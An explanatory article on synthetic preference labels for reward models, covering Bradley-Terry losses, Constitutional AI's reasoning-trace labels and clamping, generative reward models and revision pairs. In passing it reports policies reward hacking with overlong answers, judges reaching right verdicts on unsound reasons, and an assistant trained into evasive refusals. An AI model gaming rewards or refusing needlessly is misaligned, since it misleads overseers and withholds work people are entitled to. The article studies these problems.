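# Chain-of-thought reasoning as a source of synthetic preference data for reward models, and the errors in its labels

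## Preference labels, reward models and reasoning traces

Synthetic preference data are records of which of two texts is better, as judged by a language model rather than a person. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems use them to train reward models, which score a system's output during training and so steer what it learns. The judging model often uses chain-of-thought reasoning, meaning it writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. The method is cheap and scales easily, but some of the labels are wrong, and a reward model that learns from them can pass the errors on to the system that trains against it.

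The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the user preferred that response. The label records only the choice, so the pair alone doesn't show whether the user preferred the response for the correct name, the caveat or just the fuller wording.

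Developers collect comparisons because people find them easier to give than numerical scores or written example answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is much easier to recognise than to define.

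### From pairs to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Engineers usually build one from an existing language model by swapping the output layer, which predicts the next word, for a layer that outputs a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

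Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it, and a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the choice on record. A hard label records a verdict as 0 or 1. If it marks A as better, the loss is

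loss = −ln sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

which makes reward modelling, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, logistic regression on differences in reward. A soft label records a probability p that A is better, and the loss weighs both outcomes:

loss = −p ln sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) ln sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

With p = 1 the second term vanishes and the hard-label loss returns.

The slope of a pair's loss with respect to the gap d = r(A) − r(B) is sigmoid(d) − p, where p is the soft label. The slope is zero when the predicted probability equals the label, which happens at d = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a label of 0.9, that gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. Training on the pair widens a smaller gap and narrows a larger one. Ten hard labels on the same pair, nine for A and one for B, balance at the same gap, because there the gradient from the label for B is nine times as large as the gradient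 from each label for A. With a single hard label, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so only the other pairs and the limits on training restrict how far apart the scores move. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners usually make just one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

Soft labels come from several sources. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as 0.5. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) showed a language model two numbered responses and used its probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token (roughly, the next word), which gives labels such as 0.6 and 0.4. Label smoothing, as formulated by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, is cruder because it replaces every 1 with 1 − α, using the same α for every pair.

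The formula is a convenient simplification that assumes all the choices reflect a single hidden scale of quality, shared by every labeler. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process, and warns that scores for responses unlike those in the data are extrapolations.

### Training a policy, with human or model labels

The policy is the language model that learns to score well under the reward model. With human labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The team trained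 a reward model on the pairs within each ranking, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Finally, the policy wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

That last stage maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without the penalty, a policy can learn to produce responses that score well but are no better, which is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues give repetitive and overlong answers as typical results. They also point out that a reward model with good accuracy on held-out pairs can still be hacked, because the policy moves towards responses that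 were rare or absent in the training data.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, called the labeller, compares the responses in place of a human. The standard version leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which a model at Anthropic chose the less harmful of two responses according to a written principle. In the statistical terms of Liu and colleagues, a model's probability of preferring A replaces a human's, and the quality of the result depends on how closely the two match and how the mismatch affects the rest of the pipeline.

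Much of the appeal of AI preference labels is their low price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. RLAIF has become a default method, although Lambert notes that companies still value human data and AI labels have not fully replaced it.

### Reasoning before the verdict

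Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the method, using prompts that included a few solved problems with every step written out for the model to imitate. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Part of the rationale is that extra steps let a model spend more computation on problems that need it. An instruction to think step by step can replace the solved examples, and recent reasoning models routinely write such steps. The text they write is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

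An invented case shows how this applies to comparing answers. Someone asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and takes 85 minutes. Response 1 is just "16:15". Response 2 is longer and friendlier, explains that 85 minutes is an hour and a quarter, and arrives at 16:05. A labeller that has to answer at once might well pick Response 2, which looks more helpful. A labeller that reasons first might write:

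> 85 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, and 14:50 plus 1 hour 25 minutes is 16:15. Response 1 is correct. Response 2 shows its working but converts the minutes wrongly, so the traveller would expect the train ten minutes too early. Response 1 is better.

Lee and colleagues do this in two steps. They first prompt the labeller for a rationale, then append it to the original prompt and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. The trace isn't used after that, since the reward model trains on the two responses and the label. A trace can also mislead. The labeller could have repeated the mistake about the quarter of an hour, or praised the friendly tone at length and never checked the time.

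In each case above, the labeller chooses between two existing responses. A language model can also create a revision pair, in which one response is rewritten to fit a label chosen in advance. For example, the model could rewrite the correct train answer with an arithmetic error, and the developer would label the original as better without asking anyone to judge. Bai and colleagues also had a model critique and rewrite its own harmful responses, but they used the rewrites as examples for the policy to imitate and took their preference labels from separate comparisons.

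A labeller can pick the worse response, while a rewriter can fail to follow its instruction or make other changes too. For example, if a rewriter told to introduce an arithmetic error also shortens the answer, the reward model can learn to favour longer answers.

### What counts as a wrong label

Label noise means labels that differ from the correct verdict. The correct verdict is clear for a sum or a train time, but not for most prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that preference labels are judgements on which two reasonable people may differ. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found considerable disagreement even among people who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish incorrect pairs from ambiguous ones. Their ambiguous example is a request for help with an outdoor running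 routine, where one response asks what kind of running the user likes and the other asks what kind of programme the user wants. It would be hard to call either label an error. In practice, researchers measure noise against a chosen reference, such as the majority view of several annotators, and the measured rate depends on that choice.

Random noise affects all pairs with equal probability. If each label flips with probability ε, a pair for which A should win with probability P yields a label for A with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)P. Christiano and colleagues built this kind of noise into their reward model by assuming that the human picks at random 10% of the time. Half of those random picks are right, so ε is 5%, and the predicted probability never rises above 95%, however large the gap in scores.

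Systematic noise depends on features of the pair. The labeller that prefers the friendly answer about the train will tend to make the same mistake on the next friendly, wrong answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an annotator who rewards confidence even in a false answer. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the two responses can affect an AI labeller's verdict, especially when the labeller is a smaller model, so they averaged over both orders. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that AI labels agreed well with human ones on some kinds of prompt and poorly on others.

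More data helps with random errors, which tend to cancel over many pairs, but it does not weaken a consistent bias towards friendly answers. The reward model learns that bias as part of what "better" means. Wang and colleagues tried standard techniques for learning from noisy labels and judged them a poor fit for preference data, because those techniques typically assume that errors do not depend on the example.

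Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data are "low-noise and high-bias". In other words, human errors are mostly random and model errors mostly systematic. This is a fair starting point, but human labels also contain systematic errors. For example, an earlier Anthropic assistant kept refusing to engage after an objectionable question, which Bai and colleagues attribute to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive replies.

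"Self-consistency" has two meanings here. It can mean a sampling technique, in which the labeller writes several reasoning traces for one question and the developer averages or votes over the verdicts. Bai and colleagues averaged over five traces. It can also mean a property of the labeller, namely whether its verdict stays the same when the question is repeated or the order of the responses is swapped. The findings Lambert cites, that language models are inconsistent evaluators, concern this property. Neither meaning implies that the verdicts are correct. A labeller that always picks the friendlier response, even when it is worse, is perfectly consistent, and voting over its traces returns the same mistake.

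### The ceiling on agreement with people

The usual measure of a labeller is labeller agreement, the share of its verdicts that match reference labels, normally from humans. Lee and colleagues round each soft label to a hard one and count the matches. Guessing scores 50%, but the highest achievable score is less clear because the human labels are noisy too. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of that data agreed 77.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. Noisy labels also limit reward models. Ouyang and colleagues' models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of new annotators 69.6% of the time.

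Annotator disagreement limits how often even a flawless labeller can match human labels. Suppose every pair has one true answer and each annotator finds it independently with probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, which implies a q of about 83%. A flawless labeller would therefore match a single annotator on only about 83% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, the majority vote of three annotators would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%.

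The close match supports only limited conclusions. Agreement in that study ran from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators and the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, so no single value of q fits everyone. If annotators share a bias, a labeller with the same bias can also score above the supposed ceiling. The labeller's score also depends on which pairs are tested. For their summarisation test, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human annotators had been highly confident, and a labeller can match people far more often on such pairs than on a random sample.

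## How a model reasons its way to a preference label

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues took harmlessness labels from a language model and kept human labels for helpfulness. A constitution of 16 principles guided the model, and they say they picked these principles in an ad hoc way for research.

The prompts came from red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful replies. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them, and a language model produced another 140,335 after seeing examples. Each prompt then went through the same steps:

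1. A model that had already learned from revised, less harmful answers wrote two responses.
2. The software drew one of the 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. A second model, the labeller, received a few hand-written examples of the task, then the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B).
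4. The labeller's reply opened with the words "Let's think step-by-step", and the labeller continued it with a reasoning trace.
5. The team read off the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as the labeller's answer and rescaled them to add up to one. If "(A)" had probability 0.45 and "(B)" had 0.05, the label for A would be 0.9.

With one comparison per prompt, this produced 182,831 labelled pairs. The team trained a single reward model on these pairs and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The policy started as a copy of the model that wrote the response pairs. Bai and colleagues suspected this helps, because the reward model then learns from the kind of text the policy will write, at least early in training.

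Drawing the principles at random limits the effect of a badly worded one. If one principle favours apologetic answers, it affects about one label in sixteen instead of all of them. The team found that reward models trained on the mixture of principles behaved more robustly than those trained with a single principle.

Another version had no traces, and the labeller answered at once. That labeller was a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. For the version with traces, the team used a model trained on human feedback because it wrote better reasoning. Any difference between the two versions could therefore come from the labeller as well as from the reasoning.

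### Why a trace makes the label overconfident

A labeller is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of its 0.8 labels should be correct. Bai and colleagues found their labeller reasonably well calibrated on 438 comparisons that Anthropic staff had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In the version without traces, soft labels also gave much better results than hard ones.

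Adding a reasoning trace made the model's label probabilities poorly calibrated. A trace typically ends by naming the better option, and the model is then almost certain to repeat that choice as its label. The probability it gives each option is therefore nearly 0 or nearly 1, even when the two options are close in quality.

The labeller's doubt has moved into the choice of trace. Its overall probability for A is an average over all the traces it might write:

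P(A) = Σ P(trace) × P(A | trace)

Suppose the labeller would favour A in 70 traces out of 100, and each trace gives its favourite a probability of 0.98. The average probability for A is about 0.69, which is a sensible label for a close call. But a developer who samples one trace gets either 0.98 or 0.02. Bai and colleagues point out that a proper soft label would require several traces for every pair, which multiplies the computation needed.

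Labellers that answer immediately can be overconfident too. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes the next-token probabilities of language-model judges as badly overconfident. The good calibration in Constitutional AI came from one labeller on one set of questions, so it is weak evidence about other models.

### Clamping the labels

To address this, the team clamped the probabilities between a floor and a ceiling. With limits of 40% and 60%, every label above 60% becomes 60% and every label below 40% becomes 40%. The team first tried 20% and 80%, which helped slightly. The narrower range helped more, and they used it for their main results.

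Clamping a soft label p shrinks both the score gap that minimizes its loss, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the slope of the loss when the two scores are equal.

| Label for A | Score gap it asks for | Slope at equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

A clamped label records which response the labeller preferred but hardly anything about how strongly, since labels of 0.65 and 0.99 both become 0.60. This discards little useful information, because labels produced after a reasoning trace mostly don't reflect difficulty. When nearly every label is close to 0 or 1, clamping to between 0.40 and 0.60 is almost the same as label smoothing with α = 0.4. Clamping also weakens wrong labels. An incorrect label of 0.98 trains the reward model towards a gap in the wrong direction nearly ten times as large as an incorrect label of 0.60 does.

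The narrow range may have worked best because clamping keeps the differences in reward small. The policy is trained to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point, so when the differences are smaller, extreme responses gain it less reward. This fits the team's remark that the trained models gave more extreme responses without clamping, though the team judged the benefit by reading outputs and published no figures comparing clamped with unclamped labels. Calibration alone doesn't explain the result, because if a labeller picks the right response 85% of the time, the calibrated label is 0.85, and 0.60 greatly understates its reliability.

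Crowdworkers rated the trained models, which were almost never evasive, as significantly more harmless than the models trained on human feedback. The version with reasoning traces seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without them.

Too much training caused new problems. Some models became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts. Others added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to such prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth. Bai and colleagues report these problems for models trained on AI labels in general, so they can't be attributed to clamping or its absence. Clamping probably wouldn't fix them either. If a labeller favours kind phrases, clamped labels still reward them, though by less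 per pair, and a policy that trains for long enough can earn that reward on every reply. The team reduced these problems somewhat by rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers.

### Keeping the trace

In Constitutional AI, the trace has done its job once the label exists. Other developers keep it and train a generative reward model, which writes a critique of the two responses before it gives a verdict. This makes it much like a labeller, except that it has trained on preference pairs. Each training example needs a trace as well as a label, and the loss has a term for each:

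loss = −ln P(trace | prompt, responses) − ln P(label | prompt, responses, trace)

People seldom write down their reasons when they compare responses. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) had about 40,500 comparisons with written human feedback, from the HelpSteer3 dataset, but gathered a million with only labels. A model therefore has to generate most of the reasoning traces used for training.

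The simplest way to get these traces is to sample several for a pair with a known label and keep those that reach the right verdict. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, built on this idea to train a judge called Con-J. For each pair, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight judgments, each with a rationale and a choice. The team paired judgments that agreed with the human label with ones that didn't, then trained the model to make the correct judgments more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

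Sometimes all eight judgments favour the same response, so they can't supply both a good and a bad example. The team therefore also gave the model hints that named one response as better and asked for a judgment to match, once with the correct hint and once with the wrong one. Every prompt could then supply both examples. The table gives the resulting accuracy, in percent, on the team's own test data.

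| Version | Text creation | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitating correct judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Contrasting pairs, no hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Full Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Ordinary reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

Imitating correct judgments hardly helped. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model picks up what those judgments have in common. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for one pair of answers, and with the numbers swapped it is correct for another. A model can learn this wording without learning to find the errors. Hints added 11 points on text creation, but that was the only task with a clear advantage over an ordinary reward model.

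Training on rationales made Con-J harder to mislead. The researchers used maths problems in which the preferred answer was always the correct one, and had GPT-4o rewrite some of the training answers so that style or length also indicated which answer was preferred. On test pairs where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, Con-J was more accurate than a version trained without rationales when more than about a fifth of the training data carried the style cue, or more than about a third carried the length cue. On unmodified test pairs, the two versions did about equally well.

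### Writing a justification for a known label

GRAM-R² uses a dedicated model to defend a given answer, rather than giving a general model a hint. Wang, Mu and colleagues call this a preference-proving model. It takes a prompt, two responses and a label, and writes an argument for that label. They trained it on the human explanations in HelpSteer3, then used it to write justifications for the million labelled pairs. Finally, they trained a separate reward model on the results.

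The method can also run without human labels. In each of three further rounds, the reward model predicted labels for half a million new pairs, the preference-proving model wrote justifications for them, and the team retrained the reward model on the enlarged dataset. To limit errors, the team took a majority vote over several predictions, dropped low-confidence labels, and removed justifications that were malformed or far too long.

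They also sampled several justifications for each label and ranked them by how specific they were to the case:

score = −ln P(text | pair, label) / ln P(text)

Both logarithms are negative, so the score is at most zero, and higher is better. A justification that points to a particular arithmetic slip might have a log-probability of −50 when the model has seen the pair and −200 when it hasn't, for a score of −0.25. A stock phrase such as "this response is more helpful" is easy to predict either way, so with log-probabilities of −20 and −25, it scores −0.8 and ranks lower. The formula penalises vague justifications, but a detailed complaint about an error that isn't there can still score well.

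An 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences. A generative reward model trained on the same labelled pairs scored 79.2%, and an ordinary one 76.0%. GRAM-R² was also trained on 1.5 million extra pairs, so these figures don't isolate the value of the justifications.

This kind of justification can't be used to check the label, because the label is part of the input and the model will generate a justification for a wrong label as readily as for a right one.

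### Splitting the judgment into criteria

In *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the trace itself by breaking it into parts. For each prompt, a model lists ten criteria. For each criterion, it writes two rubrics, or scoring guides, and uses each rubric to score both responses twice, which gives four pairs of scores per criterion and forty in all. For the question about the train, one criterion might be arithmetic, a rubric for it might give a wrong arrival time the lowest mark, and the scores might be 5 and 1.

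The method then moves criteria with wider score margins up the list, on the theory that the model is surer of them. Within each criterion, it accepts the majority verdict and treats dissenting judgments as probable mistakes. The human label provides a further check. Training favours the reordered list over the original and consistent judgments over inconsistent ones.

The team used this method because, in a preliminary experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model performed worse after being fine-tuned on its own filtered traces. They attribute the drop to compounding errors, in which an early mistake carries through to the end of a trace when no human checks the steps. Using the tree of criteria and starting with traces from a larger model raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 79.3% to 83.1%. A version that combined several criteria in one long trace reached 84.2%, about the same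 as a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Gains on two other tests were under two points.

Neither rule removes a bias that shows up under several criteria at once. Liang and colleagues attributed 60% of the errors they examined on chat questions to a preference for shorter answers. On a question about who created Superman, the model chose a one-line reply and treated the extra detail in the other response as a digression, although the fuller answer was the one preferred in the reference label.

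### What a two-way verdict lets through

Filtering traces by verdict works far better for maths problems than for comparisons, because a guess on a comparison is right half the time. Suppose a model writes 100 traces for pairs with correct labels. In 60 of them the reasoning is sound and leads to the right verdict, and in the other 40 the model guesses. About 20 of the guesses will be right, so about 80 traces pass the filter, and about a quarter of those are guesses.

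If s is the share of sound traces, guesses make up (1 − s) / (1 + s) of the traces that pass the filter, so the filter works less well when fewer traces are sound. On harder pairs, where only 20 traces in 100 are sound, two thirds of the traces that pass are guesses. By contrast, if a maths problem had a thousand equally plausible answers, 40 guesses would include a correct one only about 4% of the time.

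Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* about reinforcement learning, where a generative reward model receives a reward for each correct verdict. They note that, for the same reason, developers who train models on maths often remove multiple-choice questions or turn them into open ones. Neither option is available for a comparison of two responses.

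Bad reasoning can also reach the right label more often than chance. If the longer response is the better one in 70% of pairs, a trace that favours the longer response will pass 70% of the time. If 40 such traces replace the guesses, 88 traces pass, and nearly a third of those are based on length. Training on them teaches the reward model to score longer responses higher.

When a pair is mislabelled, the filter rejects all 60 sound traces and passes only the 20 wrong guesses, so every surviving trace defends the wrong response. The damage is limited because so few survive. If 10% of pairs are mislabelled, they supply under 3% of the traces that pass. If a model instead writes one justification per label, 10% of its justifications would defend the wrong response. Con-J's hints also turn the sound judgment of a mislabelled pair into an example of what to avoid.

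### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

When a model reaches the right verdict through a faulty shortcut, the label is still correct, so the faulty reasoning does no harm on that pair if the developer discards the trace. But the same shortcut can produce wrong labels on other pairs, and a generative reward model trained on the trace can learn it.

In one problem that Con-J judged, soldiers have to lay a 2,000-metre line and average 350 metres a day for the first three days, and the task is to find the daily average needed over the last two. One response gives the correct answer, 475 metres, and the other miscalculates and gives 700. Con-J chose the correct response, but its rationale described the wrong one as "straightforward and accurate" and compared the two mainly on presentation. As Con-J trained on more data, GPT-4o rated its rationales as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts.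 Ye and colleagues suspect that training on verdicts improved the verdicts faster than the reasoning.

Studies from 2026 find the same problem in much stronger models. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with the human critiques in HelpSteer3. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. On maths problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. A flawed critique might contain a factual error, or focus on a trivial fault and miss the main one, so not all of the correct verdicts with flawed critiques were guesses.

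The rates depend heavily on the grader. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used HelpSteer3, but Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and graded the models against them. Only 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, less than half the other estimate. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, at 6%, but this is hard to interpret because it was grading itself against its own explanations.

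Models with similar accuracy can differ in how often their correct labels rest on sound reasoning. In Lai and colleagues' tests, two openly available models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, chose the right response about equally often (74.7% and 74.1%). But 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. When each model was used as the reward model to train the same policy, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B but got worse with RRM-32B, even as its reward rose. Two models are too few to show that the difference in reasoning caused the difference in training results.

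More reasoning usually helped. The thinking version gave a smaller share of unsound reasons than the chat version for both GPT-5 (12% versus 21%) and a small Qwen model (35% versus 45%). For DeepSeek-V3.2, the thinking version gave a larger share (30% versus 25%) and also did worse on the other two datasets.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of human experts' specific reasons also appeared in a model's list of reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the right response about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. One prompt asked for advertisements within a limit of 100, which the experts read as characters. Both models preferred the correct response, but o3 checked the lengths and noticed that the losing response left out the product's name, while o3-mini credited the winner for stating in a heading that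 it was under 100 characters. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons. Their other reasons aren't necessarily wrong, since a model can notice something valid that the experts left out.

The same team trained two copies of a model, one rewarded only for correct verdicts and one whose reward also depended on matching the human reasons. Both improved at choosing the right response at nearly the same pace. In the verdict-only copy, however, the share of human reasons matched fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking for errors takes more work than relying on a simple cue, and it adds little to the reward if both give the same verdict. Lai and colleagues saw a similar decline in a 14-billion-parameter model, where the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose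 from 40% to 47%, but almost no change in an 8-billion-parameter one.

Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict reversed the decline. In the experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the reward was the score for the reasons if the verdict was correct, and 0 if it was wrong. The share of human reasons that the model matched rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

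*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for grading rationales without reference explanations. The method checks whether each rationale is valid and supports its verdict, then ranks rationales that reached the same correct verdict, so that a generative reward model can learn from the better ones. This made the reward model's verdicts more accurate and less dependent on the order of the responses. But a small test by Wang, Wang and colleagues suggests that rationales are hard to grade without a human example for comparison. On 49 annotated critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly when asked directly, and 92% when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. GPT-4o mini judged only 27% correctly when asked directly.

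## Revised responses as preference pairs

In a revision pair, the label comes first and a model rewrites a response to fit it. In the train example, the model would take the friendly answer that gives 16:05 and correct only its arithmetic. The new version would be just as long and friendly but give 16:15, so the developer would label it as better.

This reasoning is counterfactual, because it concerns how a response would have read if one thing about it had been different. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, express it in the notation of causal inference. They write a response as Y(W, Z, ξ), where W is the attribute to change, Z is everything a rewrite leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ is everything a rewrite might disturb, such as length or spelling. The ideal counterfactual pair is

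Y(W = 0, Z, ξ) and Y(W = 1, Z, ξ)

Real data seldom contain both responses in a pair, so a rewriter has to generate the missing one. In practice it returns Y(1, Z, ξ′), in which some other attributes have changed too.

A label fixed in advance depends on three assumptions:

1. The edit is an improvement. If the rewriter turns a right answer into a wrong one, the label is backwards, and the pair trains the reward model to score the error higher.
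2. Nothing else changes. If the rewriter corrects the time and also adds a paragraph, the label is still right, but the pair gives the reward model no way to tell which change made the response better.
3. The result resembles what a policy would write. If it doesn't, the label can be right for the right reason and still be of little use, because the reward model learns to rank responses unlike the ones it will have to score.

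### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Before the labelling stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues took a model trained only to be helpful and had it rewrite its own harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The team then told it to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may break the law. Finally, they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advised against hacking. The team ran this cycle four times on each prompt, choosing a principle at random each time, and produced about 731,000 revisions.

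Reward models trained on human comparisons scored the results. The harmlessness score rose with each revision while the score for helpfulness alone fell, so whether an edit is an improvement depends on the attribute. If a developer had paired each first answer with its fourth revision and labelled the revision as better, the labels would mostly have been right about harmlessness and often wrong about helpfulness. Labels on pairs of neighbouring revisions would have been even less reliable. When the team read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, but the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warn that high reward-model scores are poorly calibrated, so the steady rise in the harmlessness score is weak evidence that the later revisions helped.

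The critique plays the same role here as the reasoning trace does in labelling, and it was no more reliable. The largest model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. When the team skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, small models did worse and large ones did about as well. A capable model can work out most of what to change from an instruction to remove harmful content, which may be why poor critiques did little damage. Critiques seem to matter more when the fault is harder to find. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a study of reasoning problems, an explicit critique step improved the revisions in most settings.

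The procedure still works on newer models, at least for harmlessness. *Statutory AI* (2026) used it as a baseline, and it cut the share of harmful responses by at least 42 percentage points, as rated by each of two language-model judges.

Bai and colleagues trained a model to imitate their revisions, so the original answers dropped out of the data. Later work kept both versions and paired them as preference data. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a prompt, rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each of a list of principles, and revises the answer only if some rating is below 3. This threshold avoids needless edits to good answers. One of the paper's examples shows that an edit can improve an answer on one principle and worsen it on another. A user asks where to buy a gun for protection, and the principles call for balanced cultural perspectives and for brevity. The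 revision adds a passage on how different communities regard gun ownership, which improves the balance but makes the answer longer.

The team trained GPT-4.1 mini on 1,364 of these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its average score for following the principles rose only from 1.68 to 1.70 out of 5. A copy trained to imitate 1,664 revised answers reached 4.60. This isn't a fair comparison of the two training methods, because the DPO run used a learning-rate multiplier 20 times smaller and fewer passes over the data. It may have changed the model too little.

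### Is the edit an improvement?

A rewriter that sees only the prompt and the first response has to find any fault without help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes this intrinsic self-correction from revision guided by outside evidence, such as search results or program output. Success with outside evidence doesn't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested intrinsic self-correction in 29 openly available models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Zhang also counted how many wrong answers each model fixed and how many right answers it made wrong. Zhang didn't build preference pairs, but these counts can be used to calculate how many labels would be wrong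 if a developer labelled every revision as better. The last column below gives that share among pairs with exactly one correct answer.

| Model and test | First answers correct | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 381 | 44 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 130 | 44 | 25% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 86% | 96 | 40 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 122 | 159 | 57% |

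The starting accuracy matters as much as the skill of the reviser. If a is the share of first answers that are correct, h the share of those that revision spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes, then

share of wrong labels = ah / (ah + (1 − a)f)

Both Llama models fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger model changed 5%. The larger model would still have produced far more wrong labels, because it had so many more right answers to begin with. As a policy improves, the labels on its revision pairs get worse unless the reviser also becomes less likely to change right answers to wrong ones.

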